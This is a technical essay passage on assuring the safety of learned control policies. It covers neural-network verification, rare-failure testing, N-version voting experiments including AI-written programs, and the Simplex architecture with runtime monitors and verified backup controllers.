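When a full proof is not feasible, a tool can bound the probability that the policy chooses an unsafe action for inputs in X. Some tools also map the region of inputs where the policy fails, which tells the developer where to collect more training data. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft-advisory network, while a probabilistic method, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. The speed is well worth the incomplete coverage when debugging, but the missing 9.5% of the unsafe region matters a great deal for a safety claim.

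Small probabilities also add up quickly in a controller. Suppose an analysis shows that at most 1 input in 10,000 leads to an unsafe action. If a car makes ten decisions a second and each input is drawn independently at random from X, it could take an unsafe action about every 17 minutes on average. Real inputs are not drawn this way, because a car that encounters one unsafe input may encounter several in a row, and an attacker would try to produce them.

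On one image benchmark in the competition, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. At most 171 of the properties can therefore hold, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The conflict probably arose because NNV's entry included a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Searching for rare failures

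Unlike proof, testing needs only a simulator and a way to recognise a failure, and it works on networks of any size or type. But random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. If a policy crashes in 1 of every 100,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 random runs will contain no crash.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an early study of rare failures in reinforcement-learning policies, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to predict which situations lead to failure and concentrated the tests there. A good policy fails too rarely to provide training examples, so they trained the network on related but weaker policies, such as earlier versions from the same training run, which fail more often and perhaps in similar ways. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures within minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

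The same search can also estimate how often the policy fails, provided the tester corrects for having picked the hard cases. Suppose the predictor selects 1% of starting situations and all failures lie within that 1%. Tests drawn from it will fail 100 times as often as random tests, so multiplying their failure rate by 0.01 gives the true rate. If some failures lie outside the 1%, the estimate will be too low, so the tester must give every situation some chance of selection. Even then, a type of failure that the weaker policies never showed can take a very long time to find.

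Later methods for finding failures, which Manganaris and colleagues survey under the name falsification, often replace the yes-or-no outcome with a margin. For a following car, the margin of a run could be the smallest amount by which the gap exceeded the required distance. A run with a margin of 3 metres was closer to failure than one with 12 metres, so an optimisation program can search for smaller and smaller margins until it finds a negative one, which is a failure. Some researchers have trained a reinforcement-learning adversary to do this. Others steer the tests towards patterns of network activity that earlier tests did not produce. Such searches perform unevenly. For example, the failure-predicting tests of Thomas and colleagues caught far more faulty parking policies with one training algorithm than with another.

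Developers must still repair a policy after finding a counterexample. Some techniques correct a specific fault inside a network, but Manganaris and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied them to classifiers, generative models and policies that choose from a fixed set of actions. Extending them to policies for real robots, which move in more complex ways, needs further work, so the developer of a driving policy may have to retrain it instead. Retraining can change every weight, so the old proofs and test results no longer apply.

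### How much a clean test record proves

If a policy fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn equals ln 20, which is about 3. After n failure-free hours, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 333 hours. The usual target for the most dangerous failures in civil aircraft is one per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli described this obstacle in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

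Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record allows one to predict. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the outset, then after n hours without a failure the probability of another n clean hours is

∫ n·e^(−λn) · e^(−λn) dλ = 1/2

with λ running from 0 to infinity. Ten thousand clean hours therefore justify no more than an even bet on the next ten thousand. To claim more, one needs evidence of another kind.

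Using more machines shortens the wait but creates other problems. A million cars driving without a break would collect 3 billion hours in about four months, but the developer would first have to put an unproven policy into all of them. A thousand computers, each simulating traffic a thousand times faster than real time, would take the same four months without endangering anyone, but they would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. The Breakout policy that failed when given camera images of the game shows that such a bound may be a poor guide to the failure rate on real roads.

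This limit is the best argument for proof over testing, because a proof requires no failure-free hours. But a proof doesn't give a failure rate, because it establishes only that the policy is safe if its assumptions hold. Measuring how often those assumptions fail in traffic is subject to the same limit on rare events.

### What a proof leaves uncovered

Every multi-step proof depends on a model of the world. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark models a quadrotor with a small network trained to imitate its motion. The 68 properties that α,β-CROWN proved hold for this model, but a real quadrotor in gusty wind may behave differently. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, along with whether a guarantee should apply to a single model or to a set of possible environments. Covering a larger set is safer, but it makes the proof harder, and the verifier may not reach an answer.

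Perception is a separate gap in verification because nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a taxiway. LinearizeNN uses a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to four numbers, which makes the proof feasible. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and it cannot establish whether those include images taken with a dirty lens or in low sun.

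Finally, verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while computers round. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another. For the next edition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter procedure that checks each counterexample in one fixed software environment. They concede that for cases very close to the limit, no verdict holds for every implementation. A developer can guard against rounding by proving the property with some margin, and at least one tool, PyRAT, takes rounding into account. Neither precaution helps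 if the program hangs or the command arrives late, because the proof covers the function the network computes, not whether the computer finishes on time.

Supporters of verification can reply that the same tools also work on the components that protect a policy. Computing backwards from a collision yields the states from which safety is still guaranteed, which is information a monitor needs. Marzari and colleagues suggest using maps of a policy's unsafe inputs to build recovery mechanisms. A backup controller can also be far simpler than the policy, and the 2025 results show that the tools can easily handle small control networks.

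The reply is sound, but it gives up part of the original position, since the safety claim would then rest on the backup and the monitor instead of the policy. The claim would also still depend on a model. If the model assumes dry asphalt and the road is icy, a proof about the backup's braking fails for the same reason as a proof about the policy's.

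## The case for several different controllers and a vote

Voting doesn't require a model of the road. The car runs several controllers at once, and a program called a voter compares their commands and passes on the one that most of them chose. Engineers don't have to prove any of the controllers correct, build a verified backup or write equations for the tyres. The voter's task is simple enough that its code can be short and checked thoroughly.

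Engineers have long protected hardware by installing several identical units. If radiation flips a bit in one of three identical computers, the other two outvote it. But copying a policy doesn't protect against faults in its weights, because every copy receives the same observation and computes the same command. Three copies of the policy that only accelerated would all vote to accelerate.

### Different versions of the same program

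In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy for software faults. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the underlying idea, using dissimilar computations to detect errors, back to Dionysius Lardner's nineteenth-century writing on Babbage's mechanical computers.

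If each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on a fraction

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.001, this is about 3 inputs in a million, over 300 times better than one version.

Now suppose that a tenth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. These shared failures affect 1 input in 10,000, and the other failures add only about 2 in a million. The vote then fails about 34 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding more versions that fail on the same inputs does not prevent the shared failures. Failures in which one cause makes several redundant parts fail at once are called common-mode failures, and they limit how reliable any vote can be.

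### The experiment of 1986

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests before all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 true-or-false values, and any difference from the output of a carefully checked reference program counted as a failure.

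Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

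Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, two versions fail together with probability

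(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee developed this theory in the 1980s.

### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming as Avizienis's group practised it. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

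Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that different-looking faults can still cause failures on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. That group's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger NASA experiment that produced 20 versions by a method close to the one used in Los Angeles. It also found that failures were not independent.

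Knight and Leveson have the better argument on independence, but their own data still show a large benefit from voting. Their counts imply that an average set of three versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the set of three would have failed on about 1.

The vote therefore failed 19 times less often than one version, but 34 times more often than it would have if the versions failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the share of the expected gain that voting delivers. That share is about 95% here when calculated from failures per input, but the factor of 34 matters more for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

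Defenders of diversity therefore don't need to claim that versions fail independently. According to the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR), safety-critical industries have used diversity for decades, often regarding its benefits as obvious, and formal studies came later. Knight and Leveson did not reject diversity, but they objected to relying on it for extreme reliability. They suggested that more versions might meet a given target if the calculation allowed for coincident failures. That calculation requires measuring how often the versions fail together, however, and Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require.

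### A repeat with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the 1986 specification. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 configurations produced a version that passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

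Ron and colleagues then formed every possible set of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but the average overstates the benefit. One very poor version caused 10,469 failures, over half the total for all 48, and the other two versions in a set can easily outvote a single bad one. Voting helped much less with the common mistake. The worst sets of three still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty version.

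### Sha's budget argument

Several versions also cost more than one. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that voting improves reliability, but too little to justify its cost compared with other kinds of fault tolerance.

The computer scientist Lui Sha turned this into a model in 2001. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives its three premises. Complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. The model expresses the probability R of running for a time t without failure as

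R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Suppose one version built with the whole budget has reliability r. A version built with a third of the budget has reliability r³, and a vote among three of these, if they fail independently, has reliability 3r⁶ − 2r⁹.

| One version, whole budget | Each of three versions, a third of the budget | Vote among the three |
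|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.819 |
| 0.956 | 0.874 | 0.956 |
| 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.99997 |

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper of the same name, Foo reports that the single version does better "nearly all the time". That is true over long running times, when r has fallen well below 1. But the table shows that voting does better when a single version would be more than about 95.6% reliable, which is the range anyone building a safety-critical controller hopes to be in.

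Shared failures weaken the case for voting but don't necessarily reverse it. When failures are rare, a version built with a third of the effort fails about three times as often. To beat a single program built with all the effort, the vote must therefore fail less than a third as often as each of its versions. In the 1986 experiment it failed about 5% as often, well below that threshold. Among the AI-written programs it failed 34% as often, which is roughly the break-even point. These comparisons assume that versions built with less effort would share failures in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

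Sha's formula supports simplicity more strongly than it counts against voting. Cutting the complexity C to a tenth improves reliability as much as a tenfold increase in effort. A program with reliability 0.90 would rise to about 0.99 with no extra effort. Sha therefore favoured putting the effort into one simple, dependable controller, which is the basis of the Simplex architecture.

### Policies that differ only in their seeds

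The cost argument is weaker when a computer produces the versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in the method to language models, which have made programs much cheaper to write. Extra policies are also cheap, because once a developer has the simulator, the reward and the training program, another policy needs only a new random seed and more computing time.

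*Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports that several variants of a language model, sharing a fixed reinforcement-learning budget and voting on mathematics problems, did better than one variant trained with the whole budget. A likely reason is that training concentrates a model on behaviour that already earns reward, so repeated answers from one model tend to repeat its mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the reward for a mathematics problem can be checked against a definite answer. A driving reward can be wrong, and every policy trained on it then learns from the same error.

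*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests varying the starting weights, the training data or the type of model. Each kind of variation addresses different faults.

| What differs between the policies | Faults it may separate | Faults they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Unlucky training runs, chance differences in the weights | Bad reward, inaccurate simulator, delayed sensor data |
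| Network or training algorithm | Also weaknesses of one design | The same |
| Training data or simulator | Also gaps in one set of experience | Bad reward, delayed sensor data |
| Reward, written by separate teams | Also one team's mistakes | Errors in the common specification, delayed sensor data |
| Sensors | Also delayed or corrupted readings from one sensor | Errors in the common specification |

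Changing only the random seed takes the least effort but leaves the policies with the most faults in common. If the simulated road is never icy, none of the policies will have driven on ice, however many seeds are used. Separate simulators and rewards would give better protection, but they take people's time to build, so Sha's budget problem applies again. Different sensors also help with obstacle detection, though they add hardware.

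### What the experiments on learned systems show

Most of the work on voting among learned networks concerns perception. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives more weight to networks that are more reliable or more confident, because a simple majority can outvote the one network that is right. It also cites earlier work in which combining networks improved steering control. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new reliability measures for systems that combine several object detectors.

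*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) controlled a simulated laboratory robot with 1, 5, 10 or 15 policies. Combining policies raised success rates on every task, but adding more did not always help. Success at picking up and placing an object improved markedly only with 15 policies, and success at inserting an object fell significantly when the number rose from 10 to 15.

A higher success rate does not show how often the policies fail together. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the 1986 experiment with policies. They would train many policies separately, run each from the same large set of starting positions, and compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. Nobody seems to have done this for control policies. Uesato and colleagues were able to predict a good policy's failures from those of weaker ones, which suggests that the correlation could be high, at least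 among policies from the same training run.

### Voting on continuous commands

A majority vote works when policies choose from a short list, such as "left", "right" and "straight on". It doesn't suit continuous outputs such as steering angles, because two healthy policies will almost never output exactly the same number. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) lists averaging as the other common way to combine policies, but one faulty policy can shift the average a long way. If two healthy policies steer at 0.10 and 0.12 and a faulty third steers at 1.00, the average is 0.41, while the median (the middle value) is 0.12. With three policies and one fault, the median never falls outside the range of the two healthy commands.

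Even so, a value between two safe commands can be unsafe. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the midpoint leads straight into it. Taking the median of steering and braking separately can also go wrong:

| Policy | Steering | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| A, healthy | Full swerve | None |
| B, healthy | None | Full |
| C, faulty | None | None |
| Median | None | None |

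Either healthy policy would have avoided the crash, but the vote reproduces the faulty command.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, divide the participants in a joint training project into groups, each of which trains its own policy. They combine the policies' proposed actions by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If there are fewer malicious participants than half the number of groups, there is a proven limit on how far they can move the combined action. This limit doesn't guarantee that the combined action is safe. In the example above, if a full swerve and full braking each count as one unit, the geometric median is about a fifth of a swerve with a fifth of full braking, which may not be enough to avoid a collision.

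In a closed loop, the majority can also change from one step to the next, so the car can start to pass on the left and then turn back to the right even if each policy has a sensible plan. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) criticises fixed voting rules for ignoring the situation and uses a language model to choose which policies to combine, but this adds another large unverified network to the safeguard.

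### Using disagreement as a warning

The same controllers can also serve as an alarm if the system treats any disagreement as a sign of trouble instead of assuming that the majority is right. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnects the system, because the crew can land safely without it. In a Swedish railway system, a difference turns the signals red.

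In the 1986 data, an alarm that sounds whenever the programs disagree would have caught nearly all the errors that a vote would have missed. For an average set of three programs, at least two failed on about 37 inputs in a million, but all three failed on only about 1. In the other 36 cases the third program was right, so the vote would have produced a wrong answer while an alarm would have sounded. But at least one program failed on about 2,070 inputs in a million, and the vote would have handled nearly all of these correctly, so nearly all the alarms would have been false. In a car making ten decisions a second, that rate would mean an alarm about every 48 seconds.

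Learned policies with continuous commands would also disagree when nothing was wrong, since there is often more than one safe way to drive. The designer has to set a threshold for how much disagreement counts as a fault, and a high threshold misses faults while a low one interrupts normal driving. Policies that share a flaw may agree on a dangerous command, which neither the vote nor the alarm would catch.

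The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A train can stop at a red signal, but if a car disconnects its controller at 30 metres per second in the middle lane of a motorway, another controller has to drive it to a safe state.

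## The case for a simple verified backup: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs the unverified policy with a backup chosen in advance, a simple controller with a safety proof. At each step, a monitor selects which of the two controls the system.

### From factory upgrades to airliners

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning and began as a way to change software in running factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality with only simple edits to the control program. But the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process, so the line manager kept the old software.

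Voting among redundant computers makes this problem worse. If an engineer installs better software on one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so nothing improves. If the engineer installs it on two and it contains a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex monitors the state of the machine instead of comparing controllers' outputs. Two controllers may therefore issue quite different commands as long as both meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. Sha and colleagues separate the states needed for normal operation from "mishap" states, in which damage or injury occurs, and call the shortest distance between the two the safety margin. New software can behave in any way that keeps the machine clear of a mishap.

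Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They reported that these changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. The audience's code is a fair stand-in for a learned policy because the designer cannot predict what commands either will send.

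Sha (2001) turned the method into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", as an alternative to relying on diverse software versions. He describes it as forward recovery, in which the safeguard steers the system from a bad state to a good one. A car needs this kind of recovery because it cannot undo a swerve the way a database can undo a faulty transaction.

The clearest illustration is a sorting example from Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, in which a programmer has verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and wants to use a faster program that nobody can verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. A single pass then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the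 output is correct however faulty the fast program is. For a million items, Bubble Sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while the check needs fewer than a million.

Steering commands have no such check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor instead rejects any command that might take the system beyond the states that the simple controller can stabilise. The system carries out all other commands, even if they are incorrect.

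Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its designers guarded against hardware faults with three redundant control channels, and Foo notes that each channel contains processors from three manufacturers. For the software, they used two controllers. The normal controller is complex and specific to the 777. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. As Sha reads the design, the aircraft should always fly within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

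The 777 is good evidence that engineers of critical systems find this division of labour practical. It is weaker evidence that the backup can be proved correct, because Sha trusts the secondary controller for its simplicity and its long service, much of it on another type of aircraft. A good service record is not enough to support the guarantee that Simplex offers for a learned policy.

### Why the guarantee holds

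The argument depends on the recoverable set, R, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. R has to meet two conditions:

- No state in R is unsafe.
- If the system is in R and the backup is in charge, the system stays in R until the next check and is still there when the check comes.

The monitor leaves the policy in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check lies in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

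Suppose the system starts in R. If the monitor leaves the policy in charge, the system will still be in R at the next check, because the monitor has confirmed this. If the backup takes over, the second condition guarantees the same result. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the system never leaves R, and by the first condition it is never unsafe.

This proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it covers wrong commands from any cause. It also covers missing commands if the monitor switches to the backup when no command arrives. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

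The proof holds only if the system starts in R, the monitor receives the correct current state, and its model predicts every state that could actually follow. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple components, which must also run on time. A crashed operating system or a false distance reading can break these conditions.

### A worked example

A system with one variable is enough to show the whole design. Let x be the system's distance from a target and let u be the command, which must lie between −1 and 1. The system moves according to

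x′ = x + u

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Left alone, it drifts away from the target, and the further away it gets the faster it moves, like a rod that has started to tip over. The system is unsafe once it runs away for good.

The backup commands u = −2x, clipped to the permitted range. Its behaviour for positive x depends on the system's position, and its behaviour for negative x mirrors this.

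- For x up to 0.5, the command is within its limits, so x′ = x − 2x = −x and the system settles at the target.
- For x between 0.5 and 1, the backup can only command −1. Then x′ = x − 1, which is negative, so x still falls.
- At x = 1 the drift and the command cancel out. Beyond 1, the drift is stronger than any permitted command and x grows without limit.

The recoverable set is therefore |x| < 1. A cleverer backup could not enlarge it, because no controller can command less than −1.

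Now let the monitor check x every T seconds and assume that the policy does its worst in between. For positive x the worst command is u = 1. This gives x′ = x + 1, and a system that starts at x₀ reaches

x(T) = (x₀ + 1)e^T − 1

by the next check. The monitor needs this to be below 1, which means

x₀ < 2e^(−T) − 1

With T = 0.1 the limit is 0.81, so the backup must take over when |x| reaches 0.81.

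| Time between checks (seconds) | The policy may stay in charge while \|x\| is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | Never |

Suppose the policy gets stuck at u = 1 when the system is exactly on target, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. After 0.5 seconds, x is 0.65 and the policy is still in control. At the next check x is 0.82, so the backup takes over, and it needs about one second to bring x down to 0.5. If the backup had taken over one check later, x would have been 1.01 and no controller could have brought it back down.

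The monitor can be less strict if it can read the policy's command and the system always holds that command until the next check. At x = 0.9, any command up to about 0.05 keeps x below 1. A policy already steering back towards the target could then keep control at 0.9, where the simpler monitor would have replaced it.

### Finding the recoverable set of a larger system

With several variables, designers can't read the recoverable set off the equations. One established method uses a Lyapunov function V. Because V falls while the backup is in charge, the states where it is below some level c form a set that the backup never leaves. For a linear model x′ = Ax, where x is now a list of variables and the matrix A describes the system under the backup, designers can use

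V = xᵀPx, with AᵀP + PA = −Q

They choose a positive definite matrix Q (meaning xᵀQx is positive unless x is zero) and solve for P. V then changes at the rate −xᵀQx, so it falls whenever x is not zero. The states with V < c fill an ellipsoid, and a monitor can check whether the current state is inside it with a few multiplications. Foo reports that Sha considered forward recovery a systematic design method for systems that can be approximated piece by piece with linear models. Linear matrix inequalities, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, had made this possible.

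A lane-keeping backup shows both the convenience and the cost. Let p be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and v its sideways speed, and let the backup apply a sideways acceleration of −p − 2v. With Q as the identity matrix, the method gives

V = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v²

which falls at the rate p² + v². The ellipse V < 1 fits exactly between lane limits of 1 metre on either side, so it is a valid recoverable set. But a car 0.9 metres from the centre with no sideways speed has V = 1.215, so the monitor would hand it to the backup at once. The backup would bring that car straight back without ever drifting further out, which means that the state is recoverable and the ellipse has left it out. At 0.9 metres, this ellipse admits only cars that are already moving back at about 0.3 metres per second or more.

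Reachability analysis can capture more of the true set because its regions need not be ellipsoids. A tool that does the computation while the system runs also needs to consider only the current situation. But it has to finish within each control period, and its regions are still somewhat too large.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) divide the work of constructing the backup's safe region between design and operation. Before deployment, they prove that the backup is stable in a small core region. They then use reachability analysis to find more states from which the backup is certain to reach the core, and add them to the region step by step. They repeat the analysis for different operating conditions. During operation, the monitor only has to assemble the stored regions that apply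 to the current conditions.

The architecture was tested on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first with the equations alone, then in a more realistic simulator, then on the physical machine. The robot stayed safe when faults were injected. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The learned controller was trained to copy recorded behaviour, not by reinforcement learning, but this does not affect the proof.

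### Handing control back

A monitor also has to decide when to return control to the policy, one of the two monitor tasks described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). Returning control at the same threshold that triggers the switch to the backup is a poor choice. In the worked example, a policy still stuck at u = 1 would take over just below 0.81 and push x almost to 1 within a single period. The backup would need several seconds to bring x back, and then the cycle would repeat.

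The monitor can leave a margin by waiting until |x| has fallen to 0.5 before it returns control to the policy. Even the worst command then needs 0.19 seconds to bring |x| back to 0.81, so a policy that has recovered from a brief fault has time to act. A policy that stays stuck will still regain control and lose it to the backup repeatedly. The safety guarantee holds, but the machine does no useful work. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) identifies this endless oscillation as the main difficulty in proving that a Simplex system ever finishes its task, and gives two ways to design the switching that prevent it.

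The designer can also require a minimum time between switches. Jäger and colleagues need such a rule for another reason, because their robot can switch among several backups. Rapid switching can be unstable even if each backup is stable alone, so each has to stay in control long enough to reduce the error.

Mixing the two controllers' commands in gradually changing proportions would avoid an abrupt switch, but it is harder to prove safe. Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can cancel each other out, as they can when a voter averages the steering of several policies.

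### Simplex with learned policies

Researchers have since used Simplex for secure control systems, robot software and reinforcement learning, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents an early driving system, Simplex-Drive, in which a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning changes lanes in dense simulated traffic. The backup uses velocity obstacles, which means it works out which of its own velocities would lead to a collision with each nearby vehicle and avoids them. A verified unit switches between the policy and the backup.

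Chen and colleagues proved their design correct and report that in simulation it always kept the car safe without sacrificing performance, even when the policy strayed from safe states. Only the proof can establish that the car is always safe, and a proof of this kind needs assumptions about the other vehicles. The basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that they keep their current speed and direction, which is false when a driver brakes hard.

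Experiments on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, show the drawbacks in more detail. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four learned controllers, two trained by reinforcement learning and two by copying recorded driving. The controllers steered the car at a constant speed. Twenty times a second, the monitor took the proposed steering angle, assumed the car would hold it for one second, and computed a chain of boxes that contained every position the car could reach. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, the monitor recomputed the chain in finer steps, in case the boxes touched the obstacle only because they were too coarse. If the contact remained, the backup took over. The learned controller regained control only after 25 periods (1.25 seconds) of safe proposals.

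The simulated track had six cones, which none of the controllers had encountered in training. The table shows the share of time each controller was in control with the cones in place.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, copied driving | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser-scanner network, copied driving | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Laser-scanner network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% |
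| Linear policy, reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% |

All four had trained at 1 metre per second. The network trained by reinforcement learning had learned to finish laps as fast as possible and took corners aggressively, so the backup did most of the driving for it.

The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs with and without cones. Musau and colleagues describe this as a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour, which is generous, since the learned controllers might have completed many of those runs safely without help. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs without cones. That is encouraging, but it only supports a collision rate below about 4% per run, with 95% confidence. The learned controllers were also in charge for only 9% to 26% of the time, so these results mostly reflect the backup's driving.

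The 93 collisions are consistent with the Simplex proof, because the F1/10 design does not meet its conditions. The monitor checked only that the car would not hit anything within one second, not that the backup could still save it after that. Musau and colleagues also did not verify the backup, which steers towards gaps between obstacles. They acknowledge that the car could therefore pass the check and still enter a state from which every path ends in a crash. Of the collisions, 53 occurred at the highest speed with the two controllers that copied recorded driving, and a longer look-ahead eliminated these in later runs.

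Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, address this gap with a tool that constructs the switching logic. The designer supplies a model of the machine, a backup controller and a safety requirement. In the paper's small teaching example, the requirement is that x must always stay between −3 and 8. Requirements can also include deadlines, such as returning to some region within five seconds of leaving it. The tool computes the states the system can reach under the backup until no new ones appear. If none of them breaks the requirement, they form a recoverable set with no time limit, and the resulting system is correct for any policy.

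This first set is often too small, so the tool enlarges it during operation. In the one-variable system, suppose the design-time analysis has certified only |x| < 0.7 and the policy issues a command that would take x to 0.75. The monitor switches to the backup and then checks whether the backup could have recovered from 0.75. The backup would bring x back below 0.7, so the tool expands the recoverable set to include 0.75 and the states along that path. The next time the policy makes the same move, the monitor allows it.

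If the backup cannot handle the new state, the tool tries to repair the backup by finding a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known recoverable set. For example, a backup that never commands more than 0.5 in either direction can recover only when |x| < 0.5, so it would fail from x = 0.75. Holding the full command of −1 for 0.7 seconds brings x just under 0.5, where the backup can take over. Maderbacher and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car on two race tracks. They note that the extra proofs become rarer over time because the recoverable set adapts to the states that the particular policy visits.

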